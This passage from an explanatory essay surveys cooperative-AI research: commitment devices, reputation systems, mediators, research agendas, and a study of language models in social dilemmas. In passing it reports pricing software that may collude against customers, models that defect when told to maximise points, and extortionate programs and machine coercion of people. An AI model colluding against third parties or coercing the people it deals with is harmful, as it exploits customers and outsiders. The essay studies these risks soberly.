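Only the machine needs to be bound if it acts second. Suppose the person chooses first in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the machine must match her choice. She gets 70 points if she cooperates and 30 if she defects, so she cooperates out of self-interest, without having promised anything. Dafoe and colleagues use such a conditional commitment to show how one player alone can resolve the dilemma.

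If the machine has to act first, as when a firm ships goods before the customer pays, it can't make its choice depend on the person's. In a one-off deal, the person must then also bind herself, for example by putting down a deposit that she loses if she defects. Defecting gains her 30 points in the Trust game, so any deposit above 30 would be enough. This is a contract, or in the paper's terms a multilateral commitment, because it takes effect only once everyone has agreed to it. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that most conditional commitments in society are multilateral.

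People must also believe that the commitment device works. Clifton mentions an experiment by Quek (2017) in which people playing a war game fought much more often when nothing could enforce their commitments. A company can usually rewrite its software the day after it announces a firm policy, so customers have better reason to trust a signed contract or hardware the company can't alter.

People can also commit to a course of action first. Clifton warns of commitment races, in which each side hurries to commit before the other so that the other has to give way. The classic example is a driver in Chicken who throws her steering wheel out of the window. A pedestrian who steps into the road while staring at her phone does something similar, whether or not she means to. A commitment like this works only if the other side sees it, but a driverless car can hardly stop watching the road to avoid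 seeing it.

### Reputation systems and mediators

The fourth capability belongs more to a society than to a single machine. Dafoe and colleagues use "institutions" for any rules that shape how people deal with each other, from the habit of driving on one side of the road to courts. They cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, which changes the game itself, is harder and more important than cooperating within a given game.

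A reputation system turns a person's good name into something she can lose. Suppose she plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once with each of many machines. After each game she meets another machine with probability δ, and that machine sees her record with probability v. Machines that see a past defection defect against her, and the rest cooperate. If she always cooperates, she gets 70 points a game. If she always defects, she gets 100 from the first machine and then an average of 100 − 70v from each later one. Cooperating pays at least as well when

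δ × v ≥ 3/7

If there is a 90% chance of another game, nearly half of the machines she meets must see her record. The machines can then be firm with people they have never met, which suits a shop or a taxi service whose customers rarely return.

The system also restricts the person, because it works only if she can't shed her record. If she can open a new account whenever she likes, v falls to zero. The system would also have to run mainly on machines' own judgments, because human onlookers can't be relied on to punish those who exploit machines. In the experiments by Makovi and colleagues, people were forgiving towards somebody who gave nothing to a bot. And because the record is permanent, if a machine wrongly marked someone as a defector, every machine that saw the mark would defect against her, however well she behaved.

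A mediator is a third party that makes choices for the players who delegate to it, following a plan that everybody knows. Suppose its plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for anyone who delegates alone. The table gives the person's payoff.

| Person's choice | Machine delegates | Machine cooperates without delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 70 | 100 |
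| Defects | 30 | 100 |
| Cooperates without delegating | 0 | 70 |

If the machine delegates, the person gets the most points by delegating too. She has to give up her decision for that round, but nobody has to force her. The last column shows that a machine can ruin the arrangement through kindness. If it cooperates directly instead of going through the mediator, the person gets 100 points by defecting or by letting the mediator defect for her.

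### How much of the research concerns people

Clifton's agenda mainly concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The aim is to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between such systems, or between people who rely on them, including destructive conflict and threats that are carried out. Only the sixth of its seven sections concerns "humans in the loop", but it includes some of the most relevant questions in any of these agendas: when people find a machine's commitments credible, whether they assume that an intelligent computer reasons further ahead than a person would, and whether today's results will still hold once people are used to dealing with machines. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's guessing game, students did seem to expect deeper reasoning from language models, which partly answers the second question.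 No experiment has followed the same people for long enough to answer the third.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) barely discusses people. It mentions the study of human cooperation as one possible approach, but argues that game theory is the natural foundation. One example shows why Conitzer and Oesterheld think good intentions are not enough. Two AI agents each provide half of a service, at a quality from 0 to 7, and the whole is only as good as the worse half. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus 4 points if its own half is the worse one, or 2 if the halves are equal. At quality 7, both get 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is quality 0, where both get 2. The result is the same with more quality levels, however small the bonus becomes relative to the range of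 quality.

Some of the solutions Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss would work for people, such as repeating the game or having both sides give up dangerous options step by step. Others depend on abilities that only software has. Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma if each follows the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". A more robust program cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's choice. A person has no code for a machine to base its choice on, though she might be able to read or test the machine's code.

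Simulation has the same one-sided effect in the Trust game. An AI in the second player's role might reason that it could be in a simulation the first player is running to see whether it would repay, which gives it a reason to repay. A human second player has no such worry, and people exploited machines most clearly in that role. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that people usually give money back in trust games, perhaps because they worry about how others will judge them or feel that keeping it would be wrong. Both motives seem weaker when the partner is a machine.

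The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, also concentrates on dealings between AI systems. Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, from June 2026, has four priorities: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, ways to oversee whole populations of agents, and the protocols agents use for identity, reputation and commitment. All four concern large numbers of AI agents with different owners. People are included as those owners, or as those who might be harmed if things go wrong.

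The Cooperative AI Foundation's earlier rules were more open to research involving people. Under its *Research Grants 2025*, a project could typically qualify if it involved several artificial agents, or several humans and at least one artificial agent. A customer bargaining with a program that works for a shopkeeper would fit that description. Much of the experimental literature on algorithm exploitation would not, because it has a single participant play for points against a program with no owner. The charity also preferred work with very large-scale benefits to narrower applications, such as coordination between autonomous vehicles. One of its priority areas is AI that helps people cooperate with one another, but it gave high priority to measuring the cooperative abilities and tendencies of AI systems.

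Lewis Hammond, the charity's research director, is also the first author of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which covers the dangers that arise when many advanced AI agents interact. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study one of these dangers, that agents with partly conflicting goals will fail to cooperate. They describe their work as progress on the research directions in the conflict section of *Multi-Agent Risks*.

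### Four mechanisms tested on language models

Tewolde and colleagues had six language models from 2024 and 2025 play four social dilemmas with one another: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and a version of the game about quality. They prompted each model to maximise its own points. The models played each game once without help, then with mechanisms that can, in theory, make it in selfish players' interest to cooperate.

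Under repetition, the same players met again with 80% probability after each round. Under reputation, they changed partners but could see what a new partner had done in the last three rounds. One version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. Under mediation, the models proposed mediators and then voted on them. Under contracts, they proposed and voted on payments between players that depended on what each player did. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

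| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch to better-earning models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected nearly every time. Even GPT-5.2 did, although it opened with cooperation in about 90% of its repeated games with British students. People therefore can't tell from a model's name whether an agent built on it will be benevolent, because that depends on the agent's instructions and the game.

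Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under every mechanism except the simpler form of reputation, for which they proved a slightly weaker result. The large differences in the table therefore come from how the models behaved. Reputation did worst partly because the models, oddly, cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms, so none of them guarantees cooperation.

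The experiment had no human players, and there are reasons to doubt that people would produce the same ranking. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that people give more when kindness passes from one partner to the next than when the same two people repay each other. The models, however, did much better under repetition than under reputation. Mediation requires players to hand over their decisions, and most people who delegated to agents in the Brussels experiments said they would rather decide for themselves next time. People's guilt also depends on whether they face a machine or a person, whereas the models had no reason to treat the two differently.

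The last column is even harder to apply to people. Cooperation rose to nearly 100% because the simulation replaced models that played badly. A shop can replace its sales agent with a better one, but it can't replace its customers in the same way.

### Collusion, coercion and the missing people

Cooperation between two parties can hurt a third. Dafoe and colleagues give the examples of criminals who use reputation systems on the dark web, and of firms whose pricing software might learn to keep prices high without any explicit agreement. Suppose two pricing programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation earns them 80 points more in total than mutual defection but loses their customers 100. Programs and customers together are then 20 points worse off when the programs cooperate. If each program counts only its own payoff and its partner's, goodwill towards the partner makes this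 harm more likely.

The same problem arises when the machine's partner is a person. Anthropic's shopkeeper was generous to customers with its owner's money, and a car that always gives way to pedestrians delays its passengers. One possible remedy is to tell the machine to count everybody's payoff, but it would then have to know who else its choice affects and by how much.

Dafoe and colleagues reply with the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part, and Dafoe's group thinks it plausible that these gains will often outweigh the harm to outsiders. They add that larger cooperative groups have tended to prevail over smaller, parasitic ones in both biological evolution and human history. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that researchers can also use the theory to prevent unwelcome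 cooperation, such as price fixing, while Tewolde and colleagues only advise caution.

The hypothesis is hardest to apply to coercion. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that understands people can find their weaknesses, and that one that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. They argue that when everybody gets better at coercion, the gains largely cancel out. That may be true between two AI systems that improve together, but it isn't true between a machine that improves every few months and a customer who doesn't. Even a simple extortionate program did better than a generous one in the long games with students who knew they were playing a computer.

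Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for safer capabilities, meaning those that help cooperation more than coercion. Communication is one example, because people can ignore a message if listening doesn't benefit them. Contracts are another, because they need everybody's consent, whereas one party can make a threat alone. By that standard, asking a customer for a deposit is better than programming a machine to punish her, as long as she can take her business elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded a project at Uppsala University to measure AI systems' coercive abilities, some of which are also essential for cooperation.

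Another objection is that the field set out to serve people and machines but has paid little attention to how people behave. Economists, psychologists and philosophers ran most of the experiments on exploitation. Those who set the field's agendas have reasonable answers. They expect AI agents to deal with one another more and more often, sometimes with far more at stake than a discount, and game theory applies to any player with goals. The Cooperative AI Foundation also expects market forces to solve some problems and wants to fund the work that markets would neglect.

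But game theory alone would not have predicted that Americans would return a favour to a person twice as often as to a machine when the payoffs were the same, or that the gap would be smaller in Japan. Market forces are also likely to solve only half of the problem, because a company has a strong reason to stop customers from exploiting its agent but much less reason to check that the agent still gives them a fair deal once it has learned to be firm.
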